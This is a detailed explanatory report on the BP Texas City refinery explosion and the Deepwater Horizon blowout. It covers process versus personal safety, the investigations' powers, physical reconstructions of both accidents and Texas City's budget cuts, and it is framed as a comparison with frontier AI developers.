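# Process safety culture failures at BP Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, and the comparison with AI developers

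## The two accidents, the investigations and the basic terms

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 others. Operators were restarting a process unit after maintenance when a tower overfilled, flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and the vapour ignited. Everyone killed was a contractor working in and around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the equipment. A shelter-in-place order kept 43,000 people indoors, and financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion. These figures come from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and cannot issue fines.

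On 20 April 2010, a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas up a well, set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig was 49 miles off Louisiana in about 5,000 feet of water, and its crew had just finished drilling BP's exploratory Macondo well. Eleven men died and the rig sank. More than four million barrels of oil escaped, the largest oil spill in US history according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported to President Obama in January 2011.

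The Texas City accident happened at a refinery BP ran itself, and the Deepwater Horizon accident happened on an offshore rig it had hired. But investigators of both described organisations that tracked and rewarded low injury rates while the controls against rare, very large accidents decayed. Some critics now make a similar criticism of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Whether the criticism is fair in either industry depends first on the distinction safety engineers draw between personal safety and process safety.

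### Process safety and personal safety

Personal safety, also called occupational safety, means preventing injuries from events such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which are frequent and usually hurt one person. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions, blowouts and releases of hazardous material, which are rare and can kill many people at once.

A fall from a ladder is an example of a personal safety hazard. The danger is easy to see, the worker can do a lot about it, and the remedies are few and simple: training, a harness, a guard rail.

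A discovery at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, in March 2006 illustrates the second. Relief valves protected a tower there from excess pressure, and each valve had a rupture disk, a thin plate that must burst at a set pressure before the valve can relieve it. Visiting consultants found pressure trapped between several disks and their valves, which can keep a disk from bursting when it should. Operators had logged the readings every quarter for two years, and every log showed seven of the eight too high. The trapped pressure hurt nobody, so it did not appear in injury counts, and workers could not have guarded against it with helmets or more careful footwork. Safety there depended on someone reading the log, knowing what the readings meant and having the authority to get the problem fixed.

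The consultants worked for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. BP set up the Panel in October 2005 at the CSB's urging. Comparing personal safety with process safety, the Panel noted that process hazards require many different controls. Some are "hard", such as alarms and sound equipment design, and others are "soft", such as operating procedures, supervision and the experience of front-line operators. The Panel thought that both kinds of accident mostly result from deficiencies in the systems a site uses to prevent them. But these systems are separate, and in the Panel's view an effective personal safety system does not ensure an effective process safety system. The Panel cited BP, which had a relatively effective personal safety system but whose injury rates did not predict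 process safety performance at any of its five US refineries.

That is a judgement by experienced people, not a statistical result. The only literature the Panel cited for it was a 2006 article whose lead author, Isadore Rosenthal, was a member of the Panel.

### What companies count

Personal safety has a standard yardstick, the recordable injury rate:

**recordable injury rate = (recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000) ÷ hours worked**

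One hundred full-time employees work roughly 200,000 hours in a year, so a rate of 1 means about one case a year for every 100 workers. A case is recordable if it leads to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer, medical treatment beyond first aid, or loss of consciousness.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) noted in its Texas City report that the injury rate used by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, leaves out deaths, whereas BP counted each death as one injury. The CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes a formula for offshore drilling that also counts each death as one case. With either method, the rate barely reflects severity. At an imaginary site with four million working hours a year, an explosion that killed 15 people would add 0.75 to a rate calculated BP's way, the same as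 15 cuts that needed stitches.

The injury rate is a lagging indicator, a measure of failures that have already happened. The most common lagging indicator in process safety is a count of losses of containment, meaning unplanned escapes of material from equipment. A leading indicator measures whether safeguards are in working order before anything fails. The Baker Panel's example was the share of equipment overdue for inspection, though it noted that equipment can still fail when every inspection is up to date. The panel wanted companies to use both kinds of indicator. When it wrote, the United States had well-recognised lagging indicators for personal safety but no well-recognised ones for process safety. Major accidents are also too rare, and their causes too varied, for a company to learn much about the next one by counting past ones.

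Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly fill that gap. The CSB's preliminary findings on Texas City listed four occasions between 1995 and the disaster when flammable material from the same drum and stack formed a vapour cloud at ground level but did not ignite. Each was both a loss of containment and a near miss, but none counted towards the injury rate because nobody was burned. The CSB's final report raised the number of serious releases from the stack to eight, and said that neither BP nor the previous owner had investigated them.

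A barrier is a piece of equipment, a procedure or a check meant to stop an accident from starting or growing. At Macondo the best-known barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and shearing blades on the seabed that can seal a well. As the CSB's Macondo investigators pointed out, it works only if the crew notices in time that oil or gas is entering the well and activates the right component. It also has to suit the well, and someone has to maintain it. Even a physical barrier therefore depends partly on training and maintenance, which is one reason barriers can deteriorate without anyone noticing.

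"Safety culture", the loosest of these terms, here means the shared values, beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation deals with danger. The Baker Panel collected several competing definitions and emphasised the word "shared". It also accepted that no company exists only to be safe, and it treated how an organisation balances safety against production as part of its safety culture.

### BP, Amoco and Transocean

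BP acquired the Texas City refinery, the third-largest in the United States, when it merged with the American oil company Amoco in 1999. That merger and others brought BP's workforce to nearly 100,000. Some of the weaknesses the Baker Panel found in the refineries appeared to stem from systems in place before BP owned them.

John Browne, the chief executive, ran this enlarged company on principles he had developed as head of exploration and production. He delegated authority to the lowest level that could sensibly hold it, and always to one named person. Browne wrote that he wanted managers to be "entrepreneurs, not bureaucrats doing exactly what they are told from above". Each refinery was a "business unit", and its plant manager was responsible for profit and loss as well as safety. Central departments advised and supported the units. Senior people monitored the business but supervised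 only those who reported directly to them.

Every executive and group manager had an individual performance contract, with targets agreed each year with the person above. The results fed into the annual bonus, and health, safety, security and environmental measures generally made up about 30 per cent of the decision. Refinery staff also shared in a site-wide bonus scheme, typically based 30 per cent on safety, 40 per cent on business performance and the rest on site milestones. The scheme was worth about 6 per cent of base pay to an hourly worker and had a target of 40 per cent for a plant manager, so safety results governed about 2 per cent of base pay for the worker and 12 per cent for the manager. What these incentives encouraged depended on which safety measures went into the formula, and the CSB concluded that rewards at Texas City had favoured personal safety.

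Responsibility for the offshore Macondo well was split between several companies. BP was the operator. It designed the well, decided how to drill it and had its own representatives, called well site leaders, on the rig. Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and supplied the drilling crew. Halliburton, also a contractor, designed and pumped the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well. "Safety culture" at Macondo therefore covers the cultures of at least two companies and how those companies worked together, whereas BP was in charge of the whole site at Texas City.

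### The inquiries and their powers

At least nine inquiries bear on the two accidents. They had different tasks, and very different means of getting at the evidence.

| Inquiry | Task | Power to compel evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's Mogford Report, December 2005 | Root causes of the Texas City explosion | Internal company inquiry | Team of managers, salaried staff and hourly workers under a BP executive, John Mogford |
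| BP's Stanley Report, June 2005 | Audit of operations at Texas City | Internal company inquiry | Interviews, inspections and documents; BP and outside experts under a former OSHA official |
| CSB on Texas City, March 2007 | Technical and organisational causes, including OSHA's role | Subpoena | 370 interviews, over 30,000 documents, instrument tests, data from five years of earlier start-ups |
| Baker Panel, January 2007 | Safety culture and corporate oversight at BP's five US refineries | None | Over 700 interviews, a workforce survey, technical reviews, more than 340,000 pages of documents |
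| BP's Macondo report, September 2010 | Causes of the blowout | Internal company inquiry | BP's own investigation team |
| National Commission, January 2011, with a separate Chief Counsel's report | Root causes and options for reform | None | Voluntary interviews, public hearings, cement tests |
| Federal joint investigation, 2010–2011 | Causes of the blowout, fire and spill | Subpoena | Sworn testimony at hearings held by the Coast Guard and the offshore drilling regulator |
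| Civil trial in New Orleans, from February 2013 | Legal fault of BP, Transocean and Halliburton | Court orders | Sworn testimony, cross-examination, company documents |
| CSB on Macondo, final volumes 2016 | Technical, human and organisational causes | Subpoena | Interviews, company files, exhibits from the trial |

The people the Baker Panel interviewed were not under oath. BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers, though not on those with hourly workers. The company withheld some documents, including individual performance contracts, and offered examples or oral briefings instead. The Panel also did not conduct a general forensic search of BP's email. It thought BP had acted in good faith and its interviewees had been candid, and that may well be right. Even so, its report is much better evidence of how five refineries worked than of what a particular executive knew.

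The National Commission had a similar handicap. President Obama (2010), in *Executive Order 13543*, directed it to "request" information and to avoid interfering with civil and criminal investigations. In June 2010 the House of Representatives took up a bill to let it issue subpoenas, which one supporter said would give it "some teeth" (Congressional Record, 2010), but the Commission finished its work without that power. This hampered its investigation. When its staff began to raise serious concerns about Halliburton's cement, the company refused further interviews with its cementing engineer and laboratory personnel, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, an account from the chief counsel's own law firm. BP was more forthcoming and gave the staff access to documents behind its internal investigation. The Commission's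 *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) thanks BP for this but notes that BP's report differed in scope, purpose and conclusions.

Some findings seem to conflict because they answer different questions. The most important example is cost-cutting at Texas City. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure from BP's executives had impaired process safety there. Two months earlier, the Baker Panel had said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety for budgetary reasons. Both statements can be true, because the Panel was addressing intention and the CSB was addressing effects. The Panel's charter also barred it from assigning blame and told it not to duplicate the CSB's search for root causes, so its statement does not partly clear BP. The Panel did add that BP had not always put adequate resources into process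 safety.

The investigations also applied different standards of judgement. The Baker Panel measured BP against a standard of excellence rather than legal compliance. It had no comparable data on other companies, so it could not say whether BP was better or worse than its competitors. A court has to decide whether conduct fell below a legal standard and how to divide the fault, and the companies before it have a strong reason to blame one another. The Minerals Management Service, one of the two agencies that conducted the joint investigation, had regulated the drilling at Macondo and so had its own conduct to account for.

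The later inquiries also had more evidence about the physical failure of the blowout preventer and the contents of the companies' own files. The National Commission had about six months, and when it reported, experts were still analysing the blowout preventer and investigators could not reach the rig. The CSB's final volumes came more than five years later and drew on internal BP and Transocean documents that the litigation had made public.

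## How the two accidents happened: the physical evidence

Investigators reconstructed both accidents from computer records, damaged equipment, witness accounts and simulations. At Texas City, the control system had logged flows, temperatures and pressures up to the explosion, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) tested the failed instruments on site before taking them apart in a workshop. The main gap in the evidence was the valve positions. Operators and rescuers changed some of them after the blast without recording the changes, so the CSB had to reconstruct the original positions from interviews. At Macondo, the rig had sunk, so investigators relied on pressure data it had sent to shore, survivors' accounts, and the blowout preventer, which was raised from the seabed in September 2010.

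### Texas City: three hours of filling

The tower that overflowed was part of a unit that made high-octane ingredients for petrol. It was 170 feet tall and 12.5 feet across. In normal operation it separated a liquid called raffinate into a light part, which left the top as vapour, and a heavy part, which left the bottom as liquid. On 23 March 2005 it was restarting after a month of maintenance. In 1996 Amoco had studied 15 years of its own data and found that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation.

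The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The written procedure called for a reading of 50 per cent on the level gauge, or about 6.5 feet of liquid, but the night operator filled it to 99 per cent. This was common practice because the level often swung sharply during start-ups, and losing it altogether could damage the furnace that heated the tower. An alarm sounded at 72 per cent. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at 78 per cent but did not, and nobody noticed. The gauge covered only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet of the tower, so it could not measure a level above that. The CSB later calculated that the tower already held 13 feet of liquid.

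The night operator then stopped the start-up and went home early. The logbook entry for the next shift read "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with". In the morning, operators had different understandings of which storage tanks were full. The board operator, who ran the unit from a control room, understood that no heavy raffinate should go to storage and shut the valve at the bottom of the tower. Outside operators thought the instruction was about the light raffinate. Feed began flowing again at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet closed.

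The board operator was also running two other units. BP estimated that running all three took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, even in steady operation. The operator had worked 29 twelve-hour days in a row. The only supervisor on shift who knew the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody with comparable experience took over.

| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading implied | Level the CSB calculated |
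|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 feet | 13.3 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge was particularly misleading because its reading fell as the tower filled. It weighed a solid body that hung in the liquid. The more of the body the liquid covered, the more the liquid buoyed it up and the less it weighed. Once the body was completely covered, only the liquid's density could change the reading. Liquid becomes less dense as it warms, so the gauge was in effect measuring temperature all morning. In the CSB's workshop tests, the submerged gauge read 100 per cent in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. Raffinate at 300°F, roughly the temperature at the base of the tower when it overflowed, has about 0.55 times the density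 of water. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 78 per cent, which was the reading at 1:04 p.m.

The board operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the false reading looked normal. The second alarm did not sound, which seemed to confirm the reading. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years.

A rough calculation would have exposed the error. Feed was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, which raises the level in a tower of that width by about 38 feet an hour. Starting from 13 feet at 9:51 a.m., the level would reach 67 feet by 11:16 a.m., which matches the CSB's figure. The CSB's later figures are higher, largely because the liquid expanded as it warmed. But the procedure did not require operators to compare inflow with outflow, and their training did not cover it. The control system displayed the two flows on different screens,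 and the outflow meter was also faulty. It showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when probably nothing was. The tower also had no device to cut off the feed automatically at a high level.

Staff already knew about several of these faults. Operators had reported before the start-up that the gauge was inaccurate. Technicians could not isolate it while the unit was running because of leaking valves. Maintenance crews replaced those valves during the shutdown, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the gauge. The second alarm had a two-year record of failure. The CSB found its parts worn and misaligned. Maintenance workers said nobody had ever completed the repairs, although several work orders were marked closed. On 22 March a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because the unit was about to start, and then initialled those checks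 as complete.

### From the tower to the trailers

At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower reached 33 pounds per square inch (psi), because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen above it. Operators blamed overheating, which had raised the pressure in earlier start-ups, and vented gas to the blowdown drum, a vessel that received discharges from the unit. They also reduced the heat, and the board operator began to open the outlet valve. Heavy raffinate started to leave the tower at 12:59 p.m.

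At first this made matters worse. The hot liquid leaving the bottom passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, which soon reached 260°F, well above the temperature at which it began to boil. Vapour bubbles rising from the base had been collapsing when they met colder liquid, but now they stopped collapsing and took up room, so the level kept rising even though the amount of liquid in the tower had begun to fall. The CSB estimated that the tower was only about 3.5 per cent empty at that point, and that vaporising less than 0.1 per cent of the liquid was enough to make it overflow.

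At about 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the pipe that normally carried vapour from the top of the tower. The pipe ran down the outside to three relief valves 148 feet below, which were set to open at 40, 41 and 42 psi. The pressure there jumped from about 21 to about 64 psi, a rise of 43 psi. The weight of the liquid accounts for this. A column of water exerts 0.433 psi for every foot of height, and the CSB gives raffinate at ordinary temperatures 0.67 times the density of water:

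**148 feet × 0.433 psi per foot × 0.67 ≈ 43 psi**

If the liquid had been as hot as the liquid at the base of the tower, the same calculation would give only about 35 psi. The pressure record therefore also supports the CSB's conclusion that a layer of cold liquid remained at the top. On these figures, about 65 feet of liquid in the pipe was enough to open the first valve.

The valves stayed open for just over six minutes and released about 51,900 gallons towards the blowdown drum. The drum was a 1950s design whose stack vented straight into the air. A flare system would have caught the liquid and burned the vapour, but the refinery's owners had decided several times not to connect one, largely because of cost. According to the CSB's simulation, about 32,100 gallons filled the drum, the stack and the connecting pipes, 12,200 ran into the sewer and 7,600 came out of the top of the stack. The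 CSB describes these flows as best estimates because the published performance data for such valves is uncertain.

The drum had its own high-level alarm, but the alarm's float had a hole in it and did not rise. The board operator noticed that the alarm was silent and kept treating the pressure surge as a build-up of gas. Liquid reached the top of the stack a little over four minutes after the first valve opened. Witnesses saw a geyser about 20 feet high and warned others by radio. Operators shut off the furnace fuel five seconds before the explosion but had no time to sound the evacuation alarm.

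Much of the liquid hit pipes and equipment as it fell, breaking into small droplets that evaporated quickly. The resulting vapor cloud burned about 200,000 square feet and reached the trailers even though they were not downwind.

The CSB used a model to check four possible ignition sources against the damage. In the model, the two at the southern end of the unit could not produce the pressures that had bent steel elsewhere. The third was an electrical building, but its walls showed that the main blast had come from outside. That left a diesel pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum. Witnesses had heard its engine race, and two had seen it catch fire. The CSB called the truck the most likely source, but noted that the modelling alone could not confirm it.

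All 15 victims died of blunt force injuries, probably from being hit by parts of the trailers. Twelve were in or around a double-wide trailer, which was unusually full because of a weekly meeting. The other three were in a smaller trailer. None of the contractors working in the area had a role in the start-up. BP's pre-start-up review required managers to confirm that people without a role had left, but nobody carried out the review for this unit.

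The trailers were there partly because of how the refinery calculated risk. Its guidance, inherited from Amoco, exempted lightly used buildings from further study and averaged their use over a whole year, so a trailer that was crowded for two months and then removed could look nearly empty. The guidance also gave a death rate of about 10 per cent among occupants at a blast pressure of roughly 2.5 psi, whereas the American Petroleum Institute gave the same rate for a wooden building at 1 psi. The blast pressure at the double-wide trailer was about 2.8 psi, and more than half the people there died.

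### What had happened before at Texas City

The eight earlier serious releases that the CSB traced to the same stack and drum took place between 1994 and 2004.

| Date | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 1994 | Another tower in the unit overfilled | Large vapour release |
| 17 February 1994 | Relief valves on that tower leaked | Vapour release |
| 27 February 1994 | Relief valves on a third tower opened five or six times | Large vapour cloud near the ground |
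| 8 May 1995 | An operator mistakenly left a vent valve open for over 20 hours on the tower that overflowed in 2005 | High flammable-vapour readings at ground level |
| 4 October 1998 | A storm upset the unit | Fire at the stack |
| 16 January 1999 | Liquid drained into the drum and overflowed to the sewer | Vapour cloud from the sewer |
| 23 July 2000 | Relief valves leaked | Fire at the stack lasting over five 12-hour shifts |
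| 25 March 2004 | Power failed briefly and relief valves opened | Vapour cloud near the ground |

The first of these closely resembles the 2005 accident. Liquid could not leave the bottom of that tower either, in that case because of a blockage, and the level gauge stuck at 91 per cent while operators struggled with it for 24 hours. Amoco investigated and drew up nine actions, but left four unfinished, including two reviews of the blowdown system.

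The CSB report is inconsistent about how many of the eight releases were investigated. The count is zero in the summary and three in one chapter, while the detailed appendix lists two that received a safety investigation. The appendix is the most specific, and it shows that staff recorded some of the others only as environmental events, reporting the pollution without asking whether the cloud could have exploded.

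Another warning came in August 2004, at a neighbouring unit with a similar drum and stack. Relief valves stuck open, the drum's high-level alarm failed, and about 840 gallons of liquid spilled from the top to the ground. This time there was an investigation, but the investigators blamed operator error and the faulty alarm and did not question a design that let liquid escape into the open.

The hazard was also known outside BP. In July 1994, operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a tower for several hours without knowing its outlet was shut, which led to an explosion and fire. The British safety regulator recommended control screens that showed the whole process and automatic devices to stop towers overfilling. It addressed its report to the British refining industry, including BP.

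The tower's start-up records show how operators ordinarily ran it. The CSB examined 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the one that ended in the explosion. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and in eight it stayed there for over an hour. The high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for only about five, so operators were clearly guarding against an empty tower. Both the level and the pressure stayed within their limits in only one of the 19 start-ups.

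In the 14 earlier start-ups with high liquid levels, operators repeatedly worked without knowing how much liquid was in the tower, and came to no harm. The liquid never rose as high as it did in March 2005, so these start-ups were not narrow escapes from the same explosion. In two start-ups since 2003, the pressure also exceeded the relief valves' settings, probably sending vapour up the stack. The CSB still counted the earlier high-level start-ups as near misses that BP should have investigated.

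BP emphasised after the accident that the explosion would not have happened if staff had followed the procedures. This is physically correct, since a working outlet would have kept the tower from filling. It is a much less convincing explanation of the crew's actions, because the crew was following the usual practice. The refinery had a computer programme for recording when units went outside their limits, but nobody had switched on its function for reporting to managers, and it had no upper limit for the level in this tower.

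### Macondo: the cement and the negative pressure test

The most detailed study of the blowout preventer is *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), the second volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s Macondo investigation. Transocean disputed the CSB's authority and did not fully answer its subpoenas. A court also excluded CSB staff from one round of tests on the preventer, though they later obtained the results.

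Drilling crews hold back oil and gas mainly by filling the well with dense drilling mud. As long as the mud presses down harder than the reservoir pushes up, nothing flows in. By 20 April 2010, the crew was preparing to leave Macondo so that a production facility could take over the well later. Halliburton's cement was in place at the bottom, and BP planned to replace the upper part of the mud with seawater, which is much lighter, before setting a second cement plug nearer the top.

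The cement at the bottom of the well would therefore be the only closed barrier for a time. BP and Transocean both required two barriers in their internal standards, but they accepted an open blowout preventer as one, assuming that the crew or an automatic system could close it when necessary.

The cement did not seal the well, and the reason is still uncertain. BP, Transocean and Halliburton offered different explanations, and the National Commission's chief counsel, whose staff commissioned tests on similar cement, found too little data to choose among them. The CSB's analysis makes it unlikely that most of the oil and gas entered the well by another route, such as a break in the steel casing.

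The crew could detect the failure with a negative pressure test, which simulates removing the mud. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure in the reservoir, opens a line at the top to release any remaining pressure, and watches for flow or a rise in pressure. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero. If the pressure builds up again, fluid is entering the well.

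According to the National Commission, pressure in the drill pipe returned after the crew released it, eventually reaching 1,400 psi. The crew then switched to the kill line, a smaller pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer, saw no flow from it, and accepted this as a pass. But both pipes led to the same body of liquid below the preventer, so the two readings should have agreed. A blockage could explain the lack of flow from the kill line, but the drill pipe would not have kept regaining pressure if the cement had been sound. Some of the men on the rig attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect", in which mud above the preventer pressed on the liquid beneath it. The experts the Commission consulted dismissed this theory.

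The test therefore revealed the leak, but the people reading it explained the result away. At Texas City, by contrast, the instruments gave the board operator consistent but false readings.

### From the first inflow to the explosion

The crew resumed replacing mud with seawater at about 8 p.m. The CSB simulated the well and estimated that the column of liquid became too light to hold back the reservoir at 8:51 p.m. BP estimated 8:52 p.m., and Transocean estimated between 8:38 and 8:52 p.m. This time is among the best established in the reconstruction because the two companies agreed closely on it despite their opposing legal interests.

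The crew first acted to close the well at about 9:43 p.m., 52 minutes later. At 9:08 p.m. they had stopped the pumps to check whether the liquid coming back was free of oil-based mud and could go into the sea. By then, according to the simulation, about nine barrels a minute were entering the well, and over 16 minutes the rig had received about 60 barrels more than it should have. The CSB considered this enough to produce strong signs of inflow. The crew decided the liquid was clean and sent it overboard, bypassing the tanks that could have revealed an unexpected gain. At 9:31 p.m. the driller investigated an odd pressure difference. Soon afterwards mud, seawater, oil and gas came up onto the rig.

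Delay mattered because the riser, a wide pipe about 5,000 feet long, connected the blowout preventer to the rig. Once gas had passed the preventer, closing the preventer could not stop that gas from rising to the surface and expanding on the way.

The crew then had to send the flow either overboard or into a mud-gas separator, which removes small amounts of gas from returning mud. The device at the top of the riser that controlled this was already set to the separator, and the crew left it that way. They may have done so because it was the normal setting during drilling, because putting oil-based mud into the sea could break environmental rules, and because crews regarded the overboard route as a last resort. The flow overwhelmed the separator within moments, and gas spread across the rig. The first explosions came at about 9:49 p.m.

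### The blowout preventer

The blowout preventer had several devices for closing the well. Its two annular preventers were thick rubber rings that squeezed shut around the drill pipe. Pipe rams closed around the pipe from opposite sides. Only the blind shear ram was designed to cut through the pipe and then seal the well.

At about 9:43 p.m. the crew closed the upper annular preventer, but it leaked, probably because the fast-moving flow had eroded the rubber. At about 9:47 p.m. they closed one or more pipe rams, which held, and the pressure in the drill pipe rose steeply, as it should in a sealed well. This shut in the Macondo well for a few minutes, but the gas that exploded had already flowed past the rams.

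Several minutes after the explosion, someone on the bridge pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blind shear ram and freed the rig from the well. There was no sign that it worked. The last resort was an automatic "deadman" system, designed to close the same ram if the rig's electrical power, communications and hydraulic supply all failed. The explosion had probably cut all three.

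The deadman system had two control units, the blue and yellow pods, so that one could work if the other failed. Both were defective. Faulty wiring in the blue pod had drained a 27-volt battery, and the CSB concluded that this pod was already useless on the day of the accident.

In the yellow pod, the fault was in the valve that operated the shear ram. Either of the valve's two electrical coils could open it alone, but someone had wired one backwards, so when both received power their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut. Each coil was controlled by a separate small computer with its own 9-volt battery. According to the CSB, one of those batteries had probably failed, which disabled one coil and let the other open the valve, so the last emergency system worked.

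Even so, the ram did not seal the well. The drill pipe had bent and was pressed against one side, partly outside the reach of the blades. The ram punctured the pipe but did not cut all the way through it. The uncut part was caught between sections of the ram that had no blades and kept the ram from closing fully. According to the CSB, this let oil and gas flow again after the pipe rams had stopped them.

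The agency also proposed an explanation for the bend, called effective compression. When the pipe rams closed, the pressure inside the drill pipe became much higher than the pressure outside it. No pipe is perfectly straight, and wherever it curves, the wall is slightly longer on the outside of the curve than on the inside. The internal pressure therefore has more area to push against on the outside and bends the pipe further. If the pressure difference is large enough, the pipe buckles. If this is what happened, the crew's success in closing the well contributed to the blowout preventer's failure.

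According to the CSB, other investigators reached different conclusions. Several thought that forces along the pipe, or the upward rush of oil and gas, had pushed it off centre. They also disagreed about whether the shear ram closed on 20 April, minutes after the explosion, or on 22 April, when a remotely operated underwater vehicle triggered another emergency mechanism. Video supports a triggering on 22 April, but the ram could already have been partly closed by then. Transocean argued that the blue pod had worked on 20 April and that its battery had run down afterwards, but the CSB rejected this argument.

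The reports disagree largely because only Transocean and the CSB published after all the tests on the preventer were complete. Earlier reports relied on a first round of tests, in which the examiners believed they could choose whether to power one coil or both. The second round showed that the test equipment did the opposite of what they had assumed. The CSB reinterpreted the results, then wired an identical valve in the same incorrect way. The valve stayed shut with both coils powered and opened when one lost power.

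That experiment is good evidence of how the valve behaved. The state of the 9-volt battery on 20 April is less certain. In the first laboratory test of the deadman system, the ram closed only after a delay, which suggests that the weak battery still had some charge at the start. The CSB argued that the battery would have performed worse in the cold near the seabed. This is plausible and supported by the CSB's calculations, but nobody measured the battery at the time. The CSB called its account the most likely scenario and did not rule out all the others.

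### Faults older than the accidents

The preventer was defective before the blowout, however that dispute is resolved. According to the CSB, neither pod could have passed the manufacturer's factory tests with its wiring as investigators found it. BP and Transocean ran weekly tests on the parts of the preventer used in everyday drilling, but those tests could not reveal the faults in the emergency system. Neither US regulations nor industry guidance required testing of the deadman system.

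A test that checked only whether the ram closed might not have revealed the bad wiring. The yellow pod closed the ram in all three laboratory trials of the deadman system, because the dying battery masked the fault. The CSB warned in 2014 that the tests regulators and the industry had introduced since the accident could still miss similar faults.

The shear ram also could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch drill pipe that the rig had used for all its drilling at Macondo before 20 April, according to the manufacturer's published figures. For most of the job, this final barrier would have been unreliable even with faultless wiring and a perfectly centred pipe. Transocean had recognised the danger in general terms in its 2003 risk assessment for the rig, which listed both a reservoir blowout and gas in the riser among the possible major accidents and set out the barriers against them.

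The Texas City faults were older still. The data sheet for calibrating the level gauge dated from 1975, when the tower served a different process, and was kept in an engineer's office where technicians did not normally see it. The tower's use changed in 1985, so the sheet had been out of date for 14 years when BP took over the refinery. BP then had six years to find the error before the accident. BP also inherited the blowdown system, and the first five of the eight serious releases happened before it took over.

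Physical evidence can establish many of these dates, but it is little help in determining motive. A float with a hole in it looks the same whether a manager refused to pay for a new one, a technician closed the work order by mistake or nobody knew about the hole. Supervisors said there was not enough time to repair the tower's gauge before startup, but even that explanation doesn't establish who had set the schedule or what whoever set it knew about the gauge.

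## Internal documents: warnings and budget cuts at Texas City

The refinery's equipment decayed over many years, and BP managers discussed the problem in internal budgets, audits, presentations and emails. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) based much of its account of BP's safety culture on these documents. Most were written before the explosion, without hindsight.

### The 25 per cent cut of 1999

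In 1999, after the merger with Amoco, Browne told BP's business units to cut their 2001 cash costs to at least 25 per cent below the 1998 level. The head of refining and marketing told refinery executives that this was more a directive than a loose target. According to the Baker Panel, BP asked the refineries to make the cuts without jeopardising the integrity of their plants. At least one senior manager said that progress towards the 25 per cent cut became a milestone in each plant manager's performance contract.

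The leader of one BP refinery thought the cut would be unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make all of it. Texas City's managers planned to reduce costs faster than other refiners. The refinery's fixed costs, which include pay, training and routine maintenance, fell 23.2 per cent after inflation between 1998 and 1999. Managers cut staff in maintenance, inspection, engineering and supervision, and also cut training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. They spent less on turnarounds, the planned shutdowns in which crews do major maintenance. Capital spending on safe operation and on legal requirements for health, safety and the environment fell by $33 million, or 45 per cent, in a year.

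Some of these cuts were directly relevant to the accident. The central training staff shrank from 28 to eight, and by 2005 operators had no simulator for practising start-ups.

### The studies of 2002

In 2002 a new director took charge of a group of BP sites near Houston that included the Texas City refinery. The director thought the refinery's equipment and infrastructure were "in complete decline" and, after consulting managers in London, ordered a study.

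In August, the study team reported more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001, about one every nine days, and warned that they pointed to a potential major accident. Many inspections were overdue and some equipment, including instruments, had known reliability problems, but personal safety was excellent.

The team recommended spending an extra $235 million on maintenance, mostly on infrastructure such as storage tanks, docks and utilities. It proposed no specific sum for the process units, where the refining takes place and the 2005 accident began. It recommended another study to work out what those units needed, but BP never carried it out.

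BP's vice president for refining then asked how the site had "gotten into such a poor state". The answer came in October 2002 in a review of a decade of spending. The Baker Panel attributes a report with the same main figures to the consulting firm A.T. Kearney.

| Type of spending at Texas City | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | 1992–1999 | 52% |
| Total maintenance | 1992–1999 | 41% |
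| Total capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Capital spending on health, safety, environment and safe operation | 1992–2002 | 78% |

The analysts concluded that the refinery's problems with integrity and reliability were "clearly linked" to the fall in maintenance spending. Senior managers had based each budget on the previous year's spending, and nobody had thoroughly assessed the plant's maintenance needs before 2002. Staff tended not to challenge cuts, even ones that compromised the plant. Spending did rise between 2000 and 2002, but mainly because of breakdowns, other unplanned events, and new energy and environmental projects.

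Amoco owned the refinery for most of the period in which maintenance spending fell by 41 per cent, so it was probably responsible for most of that decline. BP cut the budget again at a plant that was already short of maintenance, and was then slow to act on its own study.

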